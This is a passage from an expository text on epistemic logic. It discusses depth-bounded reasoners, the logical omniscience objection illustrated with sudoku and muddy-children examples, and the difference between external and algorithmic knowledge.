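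Bolander and Lequen consider a reasoner who, after every update, merges all worlds that agree up to a fixed depth. Such a reasoner makes mistakes whenever a problem requires more depth, much as a young child fails the Sally-Anne false-belief test. But if the numbers of agents and facts are also fixed, the problem becomes tractable, regardless of how many updates there are or how many events each contains. Bolander and Lequen take this as some evidence that depth is the real source of the difficulty, although they describe their discussion as informal.

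"Tractable" is a weak claim here, because the only general limit on the number of merged worlds is the number of kinds of world up to depth d. As the earlier count showed, that number can be astronomical even at depth two. The actual number of merged worlds will often be far smaller, but the theorem does not explain why people can reason about each other's knowledge quickly.

### Logical omniscience

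Another objection to epistemic logic is that it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. This objection is easily confused with the computational difficulty of reasoning. Suppose Ann looks at a sudoku with exactly one solution, in which the top left digit is 7. Every completed grid that fits the rules and the printed digits has a 7 there, so by the truth clause Ann knows that the digit is 7 before she starts solving the puzzle.

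The complexity results concern whoever has to work out what the agents in the model know, not the agents themselves, who are assumed to be omniscient. Agents are equally omniscient in S5_1 and S5_2, but satisfiability is NP-complete for S5_1 and PSPACE-complete for S5_2. Model checking takes polynomial time even though every agent in the model is omniscient.

The assumption has more serious effects when agents reason about one another. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example in which Ann emails Bob about a dinner and he reads the email, but she has no sign that he has, so she does not know that he knows about the dinner. They conclude that Ann nevertheless knows that Bob knows that she does not know this, because if we can work out that she is uncertain, so can Bob, and Ann can work out that he can. They note that this relies on a tacit assumption that all agents reason perfectly.

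In the muddy children puzzle, a child can reach a false conclusion by assuming that another child reasons perfectly. Suppose that only Ann is muddy. After the father says that somebody is muddy, Ann sees two clean foreheads, so she should answer "yes" when he first asks whether the children know if they are muddy. If she doesn't think it through and says "no", Bob will infer that she saw mud on somebody. He can see that Carol is clean, so he wrongly concludes that he is muddy himself. His inferences follow from his assumption that Ann reasons perfectly, which is false. Only seven worlds are possible after the father speaks, so the mistake doesn't come from the PSPACE complexity of the general problem.

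Weakening the assumption of logical omniscience can make reasoning computationally easier. If agents cannot combine separate items of knowledge, satisfiability drops to NP in the logics Vardi studied. Some researchers have gone further and removed modus ponens, so that an agent may believe p and "if p, then q" without believing q. Lakemeyer and Lespérance consider this rather drastic. Later systems allow a limited number of modus ponens steps, but Lakemeyer and Lespérance find the semantics so complicated that it is hard to see what follows from a given set of beliefs.

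### Information without computation

Logical omniscience is less strange if "Ann knows φ" means only that Ann's information implies φ. Fagin and colleagues call this an external notion of knowledge. Someone outside the system attributes knowledge to its parts to describe or design it, without assuming that the parts compute what they know or can answer questions about it, so the framework can apply to wires and message buffers.

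On this reading, an agent can have knowledge about others' knowledge, and act on it, without doing any epistemic reasoning. In the earlier message example, "Alice knows that Bob received the message" was equivalent to "Alice received the acknowledgement". A designer may need a lot of computation to establish this equivalence, but only once. Alice's program then checks whether the acknowledgement has arrived. The complexity result applies to the designer's problem and does not limit how quickly Alice can act.

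The external reading is not enough when agents must draw conclusions themselves, as the film-recommending agents do and as people do when an experimenter asks where Sally will look. Fagin and colleagues therefore also define algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows a statement only if its own algorithm returns "yes" for it. If the algorithm is Lakemeyer and Lespérance's query procedure, an agent with no stored beliefs does not even know that p is either true or false.
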